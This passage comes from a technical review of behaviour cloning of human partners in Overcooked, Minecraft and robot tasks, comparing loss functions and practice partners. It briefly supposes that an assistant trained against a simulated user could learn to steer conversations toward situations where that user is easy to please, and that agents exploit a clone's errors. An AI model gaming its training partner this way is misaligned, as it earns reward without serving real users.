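Overfitting can raise log loss while the clone's choices improve. Suppose a clone chooses between two actions. Early in training, it gives the action it rates more likely a probability of 0.7, and people take that action 70 per cent of the time. Its log loss is 0.61. Later, people take the action it rates more likely 75 per cent of the time, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.98. Each miss now adds a loss of 3.9, and the average loss rises to 0.99. If both versions sample actions from their probabilities, the later one matches the person's action 74 per cent of the time and the earlier one only 58 per cent, but early stopping on log loss would keep the earlier one.

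Researchers can correct this kind of overconfidence after training. Lowering the later clone's probability to 0.75 would reduce its loss to 0.56, below that of the early version, without changing its most probable action. A clone that always plays its most probable action would not need the correction. Dizdarević and colleagues had their Hanabi clones play this way when choosing which version to keep by self-play score, so overconfidence could not affect the choice.

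The error does matter when the clone is used as a training partner or as a human proxy in tests, and the higher log loss correctly indicates it. If people take the second action 25 per cent of the time and the clone takes it only 2 per cent of the time, an agent that trains with the clone will get little experience of that action, and tests with the clone will rarely show whether an agent can cope with it.

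Loss and success can also diverge in robot studies, though these use losses that measure how well a network removes artificial noise from recorded actions. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained policies to move a chess king between named squares with a robot arm, and tested each policy in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, the loss on held-out data was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had reached 10 per cent.

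The error in the predicted actions was no better for comparing policies. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five training set sizes, while success ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related failure on another real robot arm. A better way of representing the actions reduced the error at each step, but the arm still drifted off course or stalled when it acted on its own predictions.

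### Memory and the previous action

Some information helps a clone predict people without helping it do the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied this in a version of Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it block by block, while an assistant who cannot see the blueprint tries to help. The researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people and used log loss to train clones of the human builder. They then removed one component at a time from their best clone and measured how much of a house each version could build alone.

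| Clone | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Without memory | 2.13 | 12% | 43% | 70% |
| Without the previous action as input | 2.40 | 12% | 44% | 71% |
| Without data augmentation | 2.41 | 10% | 35% | 62% |
| Without dropout | 2.56 | 8% | 30% | 49% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The cross-entropies are for recordings of people building alone. *Data augmentation* here means randomly swapping block types to create extra training examples, and *dropout* means randomly disabling parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

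Removing the memory or the previous action made the clone worse at predicting people, but the clone still built about as much as before. Removing dropout made both prediction and building worse. The clone without the previous action and the clone without data augmentation had almost the same loss, but one built 71 per cent of the house in 20 minutes and the other built 62 per cent.

The previous action probably helps prediction because people tend to keep doing what they are doing, like the braking drivers discussed earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory helps a clone capture differences in skill between players. But to choose a useful block, the clone needs the blueprint and the unfinished house, which it can already see. Dropout and data augmentation matter more for building because they help the clone handle houses it has not seen.

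These results are for a clone that builds alone, and memory might matter more with a partner, as it did for the cooks who kept meeting at a narrow passage. In ten minutes, even the complete clone built only about half as much as people did, which the researchers attribute to compounding errors.

### Choosing a practice partner by its loss

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether human models with lower loss train better assistants. They compared eight models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning without human data, three were clones, and three combined a clone with a search for moves that earn reward. They trained an assistant with each model, then tested every assistant with all eight.

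| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built alone after 5 min | After 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (two models) | 6.85 and 12.23 | 97% and 96% | 100% and 99% |
| Best clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Best clone with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% |

The two models without human data predicted people very badly and produced the worst assistants. The models with search produced the best assistants, although the clones predicted people slightly better. Choosing practice partners by log loss would therefore have ruled out the worst but missed the best. Keeping the search closer to the clone would have lowered the loss from 1.98 to 1.91, but the researchers chose the model with the higher loss because it built at a more human speed.

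Of the assistants trained with the eight human models, only the one trained with the best clone plus search was tested with real people. Sixteen participants built houses alone and with different assistants, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated this one 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. The researchers had picked the imitating assistant from 540 combinations of training settings by how much it built, so its low rating does not come from a bad choice of checkpoint or settings by loss. The study shows that the chosen human model can be used to train a useful assistant, but not how assistants trained with the other seven would have done with real people.

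In Overcooked, Yang and colleagues trained assistants with their three clones and tested them with the simulated person, not with real people. The assistants trained with the two clones that started from self-play weights earned the most reward in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. The third clone started from random weights and had the lowest loss, but the assistant trained with it did worse than a self-play agent that used no human data. All three clones learned by log loss, so the improvement came from a better starting point.

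### When lower loss goes with better play

More data usually improves both prediction and performance. In the Playhouse, larger sets of recordings lowered the held-out loss and raised people's ratings. Cowling found the same pattern on the robot arm. The strongest rank correlation between error and success for any policy type was −0.88, but the number of demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, lower error was not associated with more success. Most policies made only ten attempts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and Cowling could easily have missed a modest correlation.

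Large differences in loss can also be informative. For the Minecraft models that had no human data, a loss of 12 rather than 2 reflects a different way of playing, whereas a difference of 0.1 may reflect only how often the clone predicts that people will wait.

Log loss may be a better guide to performance in language. The DeepMind team wrote in 2021 that log probability tracks performance well in some fields, including language. A possible reason is that readers see almost every word a language model produces, while most steps in the Playhouse are idle. A written answer also gives the user fewer chances to lead the model into an unfamiliar situation than a five-minute game does. But in its 2022 paper, the team warned that log probabilities do not always agree with human judgements of language models either.

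*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving scores based on distance from the recorded path often penalize a car for a different but equally good manoeuvre, and usually leave out how other drivers would respond. Offline scores that account for safety appear to track performance in interactive simulation better, although offline scores and simulation results still rank some systems in opposite order. This improvement suggests that part of the problem is treating every departure from the recording as equally bad.

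### What a proper test would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of log loss on teamwork. DeepMind's agents differed in size, design and training data as well as in loss, and any of these could affect people's ratings directly. A proper test has to separate two questions: whether clones with a lower log loss are better partners, and whether training with a different loss would produce better ones.

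To test whether lower log loss predicts better play with people, researchers could train many clones on the same recordings with the same network design, varying only the random seed and the length of training. Each clone would then play the same tasks with people who do not know which clone they have. If the true correlation between log loss and score has a magnitude of 0.5, about 30 clones would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. If the magnitude is 0.3, researchers would need about 85. Each clone also has to play enough games for its own score to be reliable, and neighbouring checkpoints with nearly the same loss can play very differently. Measuring the loss again after correcting overconfidence, and separately on steps where people did something other than wait, would show which part of the loss matters.

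To answer the second question, researchers would train one group of clones with log loss and another with the alternative loss. Both groups need the same data, network, starting weights, tuning effort and rule for choosing checkpoints. Otherwise, a gain might come from a better starting point, as it did in Overcooked, or from selecting clones by how they play. If the clones are meant to be practice partners, the researchers must first train an assistant with each clone, then have people play with the assistants.

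## Should a cloned policy be the teammate or the practice partner?

Researchers can deploy a policy cloned from recordings of people directly as a person's teammate, or use it as a practice partner to train another agent. The second option also requires a simulator and a reward function. In Overcooked, agents trained with a clone have generally been better teammates than the clone itself, but an agent trained this way can learn to exploit the clone's errors.

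### The 2019 Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play in pairs in five small kitchens for about 1,200 steps per game. They dropped unfinished games and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could alone. This left about 16 games for most kitchens, and 12 for Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

For each kitchen, they split the games randomly into two halves and used log loss to train a clone on each half, one for building agents and one to serve as the human proxy. The clones were small networks with two layers of 64 units, and they took 64 hand-picked features as input, such as the direction and distance to the nearest onion. They trained five of each and picked one of each by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the other clone, since a clone usually does a little worse than the person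 it copies.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made each clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. With this change, most clones playing with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and in Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen where the fastest method is to pass onions across the central counter.

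The researchers paired the proxy with several agents for games of 400 steps:

- an agent trained by self-play
- an agent from a population of three that practised with each other, with altered copies of the best replacing the worst
- the clone
- a best response to the clone
- a best response to the proxy itself, which they call the "gold standard" because it practised with the very partner it would meet in the test.

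The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone. The best response to the clone did better than all three, though not as well as the gold standard. These last two agents differed only in their practice partners, so the gap between them comes from practising with a slightly wrong model.

The best-response agent first needed some practice without the clone. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well and left the clone to earn the points. Carroll and colleagues solved this by training the agent in self-play at first and gradually switching its partner to the clone.

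### The test with people

Sixty people then played all five kitchens. Each person played with only one type of agent, which was self-play, population-trained or the best response to the clone. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01, where F compares variation between groups with variation within them). Overall, the best response to the clone did significantly better than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two agents in the rest.

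This analysis leaves out 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People who test an agent's limits are also users, so the weaker result may better reflect how an agent would perform outside a study.

Nobody in the study played with the clone. Carroll and colleagues infer that it would have done worse than the best response, because clones rarely do better than the people they copy and the best response in some cases beat pairs of people. The Minecraft study offers more direct evidence, because participants rated an assistant trained with a human model well above one that imitated a human helper.

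Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted people's moves in these games. Both clones had a lower log loss than the self-play and population-trained agents. A self-play agent trains only with partners like itself, so its own policy is in effect a poor model of the person. The best response relied on the clone, which was a better model. The best response did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a very poor model of people.

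This is evidence that a practice partner should not be a very inaccurate model of people. It does not show that small reductions in log loss help. In the simulated study by Yang and colleagues, the assistant trained with the lowest-loss clone performed worst.

A planner can fail badly when its model of its partner is slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that searches for the fastest way to deliver soups, given a model of what its partner will do. To keep the search manageable, they ran it in only two kitchens and made the clones always take their most probable action. When the planner used the proxy itself as its model, it did far better than a planner that assumed a perfect partner. When it used the other clone, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game, and the team earned little or nothing, even though the two clones had learned in the same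 way from the same kind of players. The clones' lack of randomness made this worse, because no chance move could break the loop.

### How a best response exploits a clone

Let μ be a person's policy and μ̂ the clone's. Let π° be the best possible partner for the person, and π̂ the best response to the clone. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π° with the clone, the points lost by practising with the clone are limited by

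$$J(\pi^\circ,\mu)-J(\hat\pi,\mu)\le\underbrace{J(\pi^\circ,\mu)-J(\pi^\circ,\hat\mu)}_{\text{ideal agent undervalued}}+\underbrace{J(\hat\pi,\hat\mu)-J(\hat\pi,\mu)}_{\text{chosen agent overvalued}}.$$

Overvaluing the chosen agent is usually the greater danger, because training selects for it. Reinforcement learning keeps the policy that scores best with the clone, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the clone responds to it in a way no person would.

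Suppose an agent and a person earn 200 points when they play in the usual way, and the clone reproduces this exactly. The agent could also try any of 100 unusual plans that never appear in the recordings. Each would earn 100 points with a person, but the clone has no data on these plans, so its guesses can make a plan look better or worse than it is. If each plan has a 2 per cent chance of appearing to earn more than 200 points, and the errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. Training with the clone then picks such a plan, and the team earns 100 points with a real person instead of 200.

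The same clone, whose log loss on the recordings is as low as possible, would be a good teammate for someone who plays the usual way, because the odd plans would never come up. A practice partner has to respond sensibly to behaviour that nobody recorded, so a loss can be adequate for training a teammate but not a practice partner.

Even a sensible fix to the clone can create something to exploit. Under the rule for stuck clones, a clone moves at random after being blocked for three steps, so an agent could learn to clear its path by blocking the clone, though a person blocked the same way might wait.

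More data helps most if it comes from the situations the new agent creates. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people as they play with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating. This resembles DAgger, except that people only have to play. The new games reduce the overvaluation directly because they show how people respond to the plan the agent has learned.

Practising with several partners also helps. If the clone's guesses in the example follow a normal distribution, averaging the score over four clones with independent errors cuts the chance of choosing a bad plan from 87 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. In practice, four clones trained on the same recordings would share many of their errors because those recordings leave out the same situations, so the differences between partners need to come from another source.

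### Does the practice partner have to resemble people?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so an agent that practises with it encounters more situations. Any equally random partner might work as well, whether or not it behaves like a person.

They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents had trained with several partners and still did badly. That is weak evidence, since each population had only three agents, and they all trained together. Strouse and colleagues note that such populations tend to settle on one way of playing when the reward is shared.

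The planner is better evidence because it can compute a move in any situation, so unfamiliar states are not a problem for it. It still did badly when it planned for a perfect partner, but it did well when it had an exact model of the proxy. Accurately predicting the partner therefore matters in its own right, at least for an agent that commits to a plan.

Later work shows that variety alone can achieve a good deal, even without human data. In *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and after training. They then held these 96 partners fixed and trained one agent as a best response to all of them.

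With a clone as the partner, the FCP agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups in 540 steps. When the researchers left the untrained and half-trained partners out of the agent's training, the team delivered only 4.7. The same change cut deliveries with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0. Practising with an untrained network teaches an agent to cope when its partner stands around or gets in the way, even though the network does not cook like a person. Strouse and colleagues found that people moved on relatively few steps, and agents trained only with experts rarely encounter partners who move so little.

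In a study with 114 people, teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained with a clone. The clone was at a disadvantage because it had learned from half of just five human games per kitchen. Even so, the agent trained with it did better with people than a self-play agent. People also clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a population trained together (p = 0.003), though the two delivered about as many soups, so a little human data can make an agent more pleasant to work with even when it doesn't raise the score.

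Training in many kitchens also exposes an agent to more situations, and Carroll and colleagues proposed it as a test of the rival explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 and found that self-play across many generated kitchens produced agents that worked well with people. That supports the rival explanation, but varying the surroundings does not remove arbitrary conventions. In the task where two agents must meet on the same square, Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained this way did well with familiar partners in new layouts. When the partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners.

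To settle the question, researchers could train one agent with a clone and another with a partner that is equally unpredictable but not human-like, such as a self-play agent that sometimes moves at random. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Building a more varied population

Separate self-play runs may still miss many ways of playing. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward agents for differing from each other. If π̄ is the average of all the policies in the population, each agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

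$$R(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

The added term is α times the log loss of the average policy on the agent's own move. Training raises this loss to make the population hard to predict, unlike behaviour cloning, which lowers log loss to make a policy predictable from the data. The task reward keeps the agents from acting purely at random.

The final agent then practises most often with the partners it does worst with, so that it can't raise its average score by specialising in the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues show that if at least one partner in the population is close enough to a given person, the agent's return with that person has a guaranteed minimum. This holds even if the other partners are nothing like people, which supports Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that human models need to cover the range of behaviour more than they need to be accurate. With a clone as the partner,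 the method scored higher in all five kitchens than self-play, FCP and the other methods they compared.

There is a limit to how much variety helps. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that a population has to be diverse enough to prepare an agent for people, but not so diverse that cooperation becomes impossible. Their own method uses the reward to decide which policies are plausible. It gives a policy π a probability that rises with its expected return J(π):

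$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big).$$

A high β makes good policies much more likely than bad ones. The older *Boltzmann rationality* model applies the same idea to each trajectory separately, so it treats a person's mistakes as independent. If someone takes the slower of two routes to work four days in a row, that model still predicts the faster route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person has a single policy, so their model learns to predict the slower route. The same assumption would suit the cooks who keep meeting at a narrow passage, where each person always gives way or always goes first.

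The network that represents these policies takes the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, which stays fixed during a game. Each list produces a different way of playing. Given only the earlier part of the same game, the resulting model predicted people's moves nearly as well as a clone did in three Overcooked kitchens. Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance. Part of the new model's success comes from predicting that people will stand still. When those steps are excluded, it picked the right move slightly less often than the clone.

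An agent that practised with policies drawn from this distribution performed almost as well as one that practised with a clone. Both were tested with another clone rather than with people, which favours the agent trained with a clone. The result suggests that knowing the goal and assuming that people are consistent can replace much of the information in human recordings. The method requires the reward to be known, as it is in Overcooked but often is not elsewhere.

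### Drawing partners from human data

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combine varied partners with human recordings. Their method, GAMMA, trains a *variational autoencoder*, which has two parts. An encoder reads a game τ and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers z. A decoder then predicts each action from z and the game so far. Training minimises

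$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where q is the encoder, p is the decoder and τ_{<t} is the part of the game before action t. The first term is the log loss on the player's actions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that drawing a random z gives a believable new player. The agent practises with a new z in each game. GAMMA thus keeps log loss but changes the model, so that it can represent many consistent players instead of averaging them into one.

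The model can learn from simulated partners, people or both. In the combined version, the researchers first train it on a large set of simulated games, then adjust it on a small number of human games. They then draw practice partners whose styles are close to the human average.

Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents. They played in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen with two kinds of soup, where adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives the average scores for six of the agents.

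| Practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | No | 26 | 34 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA trained on the maximum-entropy population | No | 81 | 88 |
| One clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA trained on people | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA trained on the maximum-entropy population and people | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The clone was a much better practice partner than the FCP population in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. The amount of data and the size of the population probably explain part of this difference. For Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues used 15 recorded human games and 24 simulated partners, whereas Strouse and colleagues used five games per kitchen and 96 partners. Whether human data beats a simulated population therefore depends on how much data there is and how large the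 population is.

The single clone did especially well in the two-soup kitchen, where its score was not significantly different from the best agent's. Simulated populations can lack whole strategies in such a kitchen. In one population, no agent learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA could not make up for the missing strategy. People used both ingredients, so recordings of their play would include a strategy that self-play might never find.

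In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with the clone did much worse than the best agent. One participant complained that it "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". The worktop example describes this kind of failure, although one comment isn't enough to tell how common it was.

The clearest measure of what human data adds comes from comparing GAMMA trained on the maximum-entropy population alone with GAMMA trained on that population plus human games. Adding human games raised the average score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in the two-soup kitchen. Judging by the reported standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one could be. GAMMA trained on human games alone did not reliably outperform a plain clone, so a more flexible model did not make up for the small number of recordings.

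### Newer methods without human recordings

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in many generated kitchens with six self-play partners, each saved at three stages of training. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. It learned to adapt to its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion and could either complete a nearly full pot or add to a closer one. With a well-trained partner, it used the closer pot and left the other to its partner. With a beginner, it filled the nearly full pot itself to make sure at least one soup got cooked.

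This agent scored highest of six agents when paired with people in two kitchens it had not trained in, although four of the others had trained there. None of the six had practised with a clone, so the study does not show that human data is no longer needed.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the policy's knowledge of teamwork from a language model. The model writes explicit if-then rules for predicting the partner's behaviour and choosing a response, then revises them after trial games. With other AI agents as partners, this policy averaged about 154 points across the five standard kitchens, compared with 99 for self-play and 84 for a clone, which scored lowest of the nine agents tested. Copying human habits is less useful when the partner doesn't share them, but in the 2019 experiments, where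 the partner was human-like, the clone generally did better than self-play.

### Simulated users for language models

Developers of language-model assistants face the same choice of practice partner. Prompting an existing assistant to play the user is easy, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) explains that assistants make unusually cooperative and orderly users, who rarely end a conversation. An assistant that practised with them would get little experience of people who are vague, change their minds or leave. The paper trains a language model, UserLM-8b, to behave like a user. In conversations with GPT-4o about coding and mathematics, this model gave a more realistic picture of the assistant's performance than a prompted simulator did. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates chat assistants, using a diverse set of simulated users. For training, the best evidence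 is still the experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which fine-tuning the simulator on real users' messages made it a better practice partner. But a simulated user that is realistic in ordinary conversations could still be too easy to please in unusual ones, and an assistant trained to please it would learn to steer conversations toward those.

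## Does matching the data in another way solve the problem?

Nearly all the clones described so far were trained with log loss, whether they served as teammates, practice partners or human proxies. Log loss is only one way to measure how far a policy is from the recorded behaviour. Other measures fix some of its failures, but none can supply information that the people in the recordings had and the clone lacks.

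### Covering every behaviour or settling on one

The KL divergence that log loss minimises, from the demonstrator's behaviour p to the policy's prediction q, is the *forward* KL divergence. The *reverse* KL divergence swaps the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Here x can be a single action or a whole game. *f-GAIL* (2020) explains that forward KL weights each mismatch by how often the demonstrator does x, so it is infinite if the policy rules out anything the demonstrator does. Reverse KL weights each mismatch by how often the policy does x, so it is infinite if the policy does anything the demonstrator never does. A policy trained with forward KL therefore tends to cover every behaviour in the data, while one trained with reverse KL tends to settle on a single behaviour.

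*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three actions. The demonstrator chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner has only three policies: always a, always b, and a mixture that sometimes chooses c. Suppose the mixture chooses a and b 40 per cent of the time each and c 20 per cent. Forward KL is 0.22 for the mixture and infinite for the other two policies. Reverse KL is infinite for the mixture and 0.69 for the other two. If a and b mean steering left and right around a tree, and c means driving into it, minimising reverse KL gives the safer policy.

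The result depends on the short list of policies, because the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the policy cannot match the data. If the learner could choose a and b half the time each, both divergences would be zero. A flexible network choosing among Overcooked's six actions can match such a mix, so applying reverse KL to each decision separately would give the same clone as log loss.

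Reverse KL is also harder to minimise because it depends on the probability that a person would have taken the *policy's* action, which recordings do not supply. Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence by running the policy in a simulator and training a classifier to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. On simulated control tasks, they had to add some of the true reward to the training signal for training to converge reliably.

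### Passing on the left or the right

Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a corridor five times per game. Half of people always keep left and the other half always keep right. Both people in each recorded pair have the same habit, so nobody in the data collides. The clone sees someone coming but does not remember earlier meetings.

As at the narrow passage, the memoryless clone with the lowest log loss chooses each side with probability 0.5. Minimizing reverse KL on single meetings gives the same policy, but minimizing it on whole games does not. No recorded person ever changes sides during a game, so any policy that might change sides has an infinite reverse KL. The policies "always left" and "always right" reach the minimum, 0.69.

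A third policy also receives the partner's previous side as input. Trained with ordinary log loss, it chooses a side at random at the first meeting and then goes to the side its partner took last time. The table gives the expected collisions per game, assuming people never change their habit.

| Policy | Log loss per game | Collisions with people who keep left | Collisions with people who keep right | Collisions with its own copy |
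|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random side each time | 3.47 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always left | Infinite | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Partner's previous side | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Reverse KL does not reduce the average rate of collisions with people. If a memoryless policy goes left with probability q, it collides with people who keep left at a rate of 1 − q and with people who keep right at a rate of q. The average of the two rates is one half for any q, so the choice of loss only changes how collisions are divided between the two groups. A policy that always goes left, like one that always gives way at the passage, may still be suitable as a teammate because partners can adapt to it, but it is not suitable as a human proxy.

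Adding the partner's previous side to the clone's inputs cuts the average number of collisions from 2.5 to 0.5 without changing the loss. But in the recordings, a person's own previous side is always the same as their partner's. A clone that has both as inputs can therefore reach the same log loss by repeating its own last choice, and it would then collide with half of all people at every meeting. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls this repetition the "latching effect". Recording some pairs whose previous sides differed would show whether people's choices follow their partner's previous side or their own.

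The last column of the table shows how self-play tests can mislead. When two copies of the adaptive clone start on different sides, each switches to the other's side, and they collide at every meeting. This clone would score no better than the random one in self-play.

### Matching what happens in play

Log loss compares actions in the states that people reached. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, also compares the states that the policy reaches. The policy plays in a simulator, and a classifier D, called the discriminator, learns to tell its states and actions from the recorded ones by maximising

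$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for states and actions that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones, and the two steps alternate. Apart from a bonus for randomness, this minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares p and q with their average m:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

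Clone A from the doorway example had a low log loss, although its team spent most of the game jammed. If the recordings continue through the jams, a discriminator can easily distinguish the team's play from human play.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested whether adversarial methods gain more from matching states or from the direction of the divergence. They compared behavioral cloning with two adversarial methods that match both states and actions, one using reverse KL and the other forward KL. With 32 demonstrations of the running task HalfCheetah, cloning scored 872, the reverse KL method 8,347 and the forward KL method 8,302. The direction made little difference, so most of the gain came from matching states.

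The size of that gain depends on the setup. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept only one step in 20 from each demonstration, so the clone had little data, while the adversarial methods could also train in the simulator. Spencer and colleagues' clones matched their demonstrator on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment doesn't settle which direction is better when people do a task in several ways.

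In a team game, the simulator also needs a partner for the policy being trained. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) trains policies for all the agents together, using recordings of the demonstrators playing with each other. Ideally, each policy would learn alongside the other demonstrators, but recordings cannot respond to a new move, so it learns alongside the other policies being trained. The derivation also assumes that the inferred rewards have a single equilibrium, which is false for two people passing in a corridor, where both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria.

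The policies in this method choose their actions independently, given the state, so two memoryless clones in the corridor cannot reproduce the recorded mixture of left-keeping and right-keeping pairs. If both choose at random, they collide half the time. If both always go left, they never collide, but they also never reproduce the right-keeping half of the data. When the discriminator sees both agents' choices at one meeting, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clones' choices and the data is 0.216 in both cases, so training could end with either behavior.

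A separate discriminator for each agent may miss the problem. Each random clone goes left half the time, just as people do, so the error is visible only if the discriminator's input includes the collision. *DecompGAIL* (2025), a method for simulating traffic, uses the per-agent design because it is closer to how human drivers make decisions. It also adds the rewards of nearby agents to each agent's own.

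*Moment matching* describes these methods in a more general way. A moment is the average of some function over play, such as the number of collisions per game. If the learner matches the demonstrator's average for every function in a set that includes the true reward, it earns the same return, even if nobody knows which function is the reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat training as a game in which a discriminator looks for the function with the largest mismatch,

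$$\max_{f}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right),$$

and the policy tries to reduce it. The functions can stand for possible rewards, as here, or for possible Q-functions, which give the total reward expected after an action. If ε is the mismatch that remains after training, H the length of the game and u the recoverability bound, the possible loss in return grows as follows.

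| Functions to match | Needs a simulator | Needs answers from the demonstrator | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | εH |
| Q-functions, in recorded states | No | No | εH² |
| Q-functions, in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | εuH |

Swamy and colleagues also construct a case where the middle method actually loses an amount proportional to εH². A cleverer way of matching Q-functions therefore cannot remove the drop in performance that comes from using only recordings.

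A simulator brings its own difficulties. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, note that adversarial training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, and in early Overcooked trials Carroll and colleagues got better results from plain cloning. Watson and colleagues avoid the discriminator. They first train a clone q by log loss, then use it to define a reward for further practice,

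$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)},$$

where p₀ is a default policy, such as an even choice among the actions, and α sets the scale. With six actions and α = 1, an action to which the clone gives a probability of 0.9 earns 1.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 loses 2.81. Watson and colleagues design the clone to fall back on the default policy in unfamiliar states, where the reward is then zero, so the agent has a reason to return to familiar ones. A partner with different habits may not let it. Even a perfect match covers only the partners in the recordings, as the earlier example of an exact copy with a large regret gap showed.

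### Remembering the partner

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary cross-entropy but gives the policy its last five games with the same partner as input. The paper creates 36 artificial partners with different hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes, and trains a best response to each. These best responses, which are already adapted to their partners, serve as the demonstrators. A transformer then learns to predict their actions from the current situation and the earlier games.

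Wang and colleagues tested it in five Overcooked kitchens with new artificial partners. HSP in the table is a reinforcement learning agent that trained with the same kind of partners.

| Agent | What it remembers | Ring kitchen | Ring with several recipes | Counter Circuit | Average of five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Nothing | 26 | 9 | 11 | 51 |
| Clone with memory | Current game | 28 | 22 | 15 | 53 |
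| HSP | Current game | 41 | 29 | 21 | 56 |
| CooT | Last five games | 38 | 46 | 28 | 69 |

Both clones also learned from best responses, so CooT's lead over them did not come from better demonstrators. Some of the lead may come from CooT's larger network. Memory helped most where the cooks depended on each other. In a kitchen where they could keep out of each other's way, the plain clone scored 99 and CooT 102. Remembering more than five games made CooT worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information about the partner.

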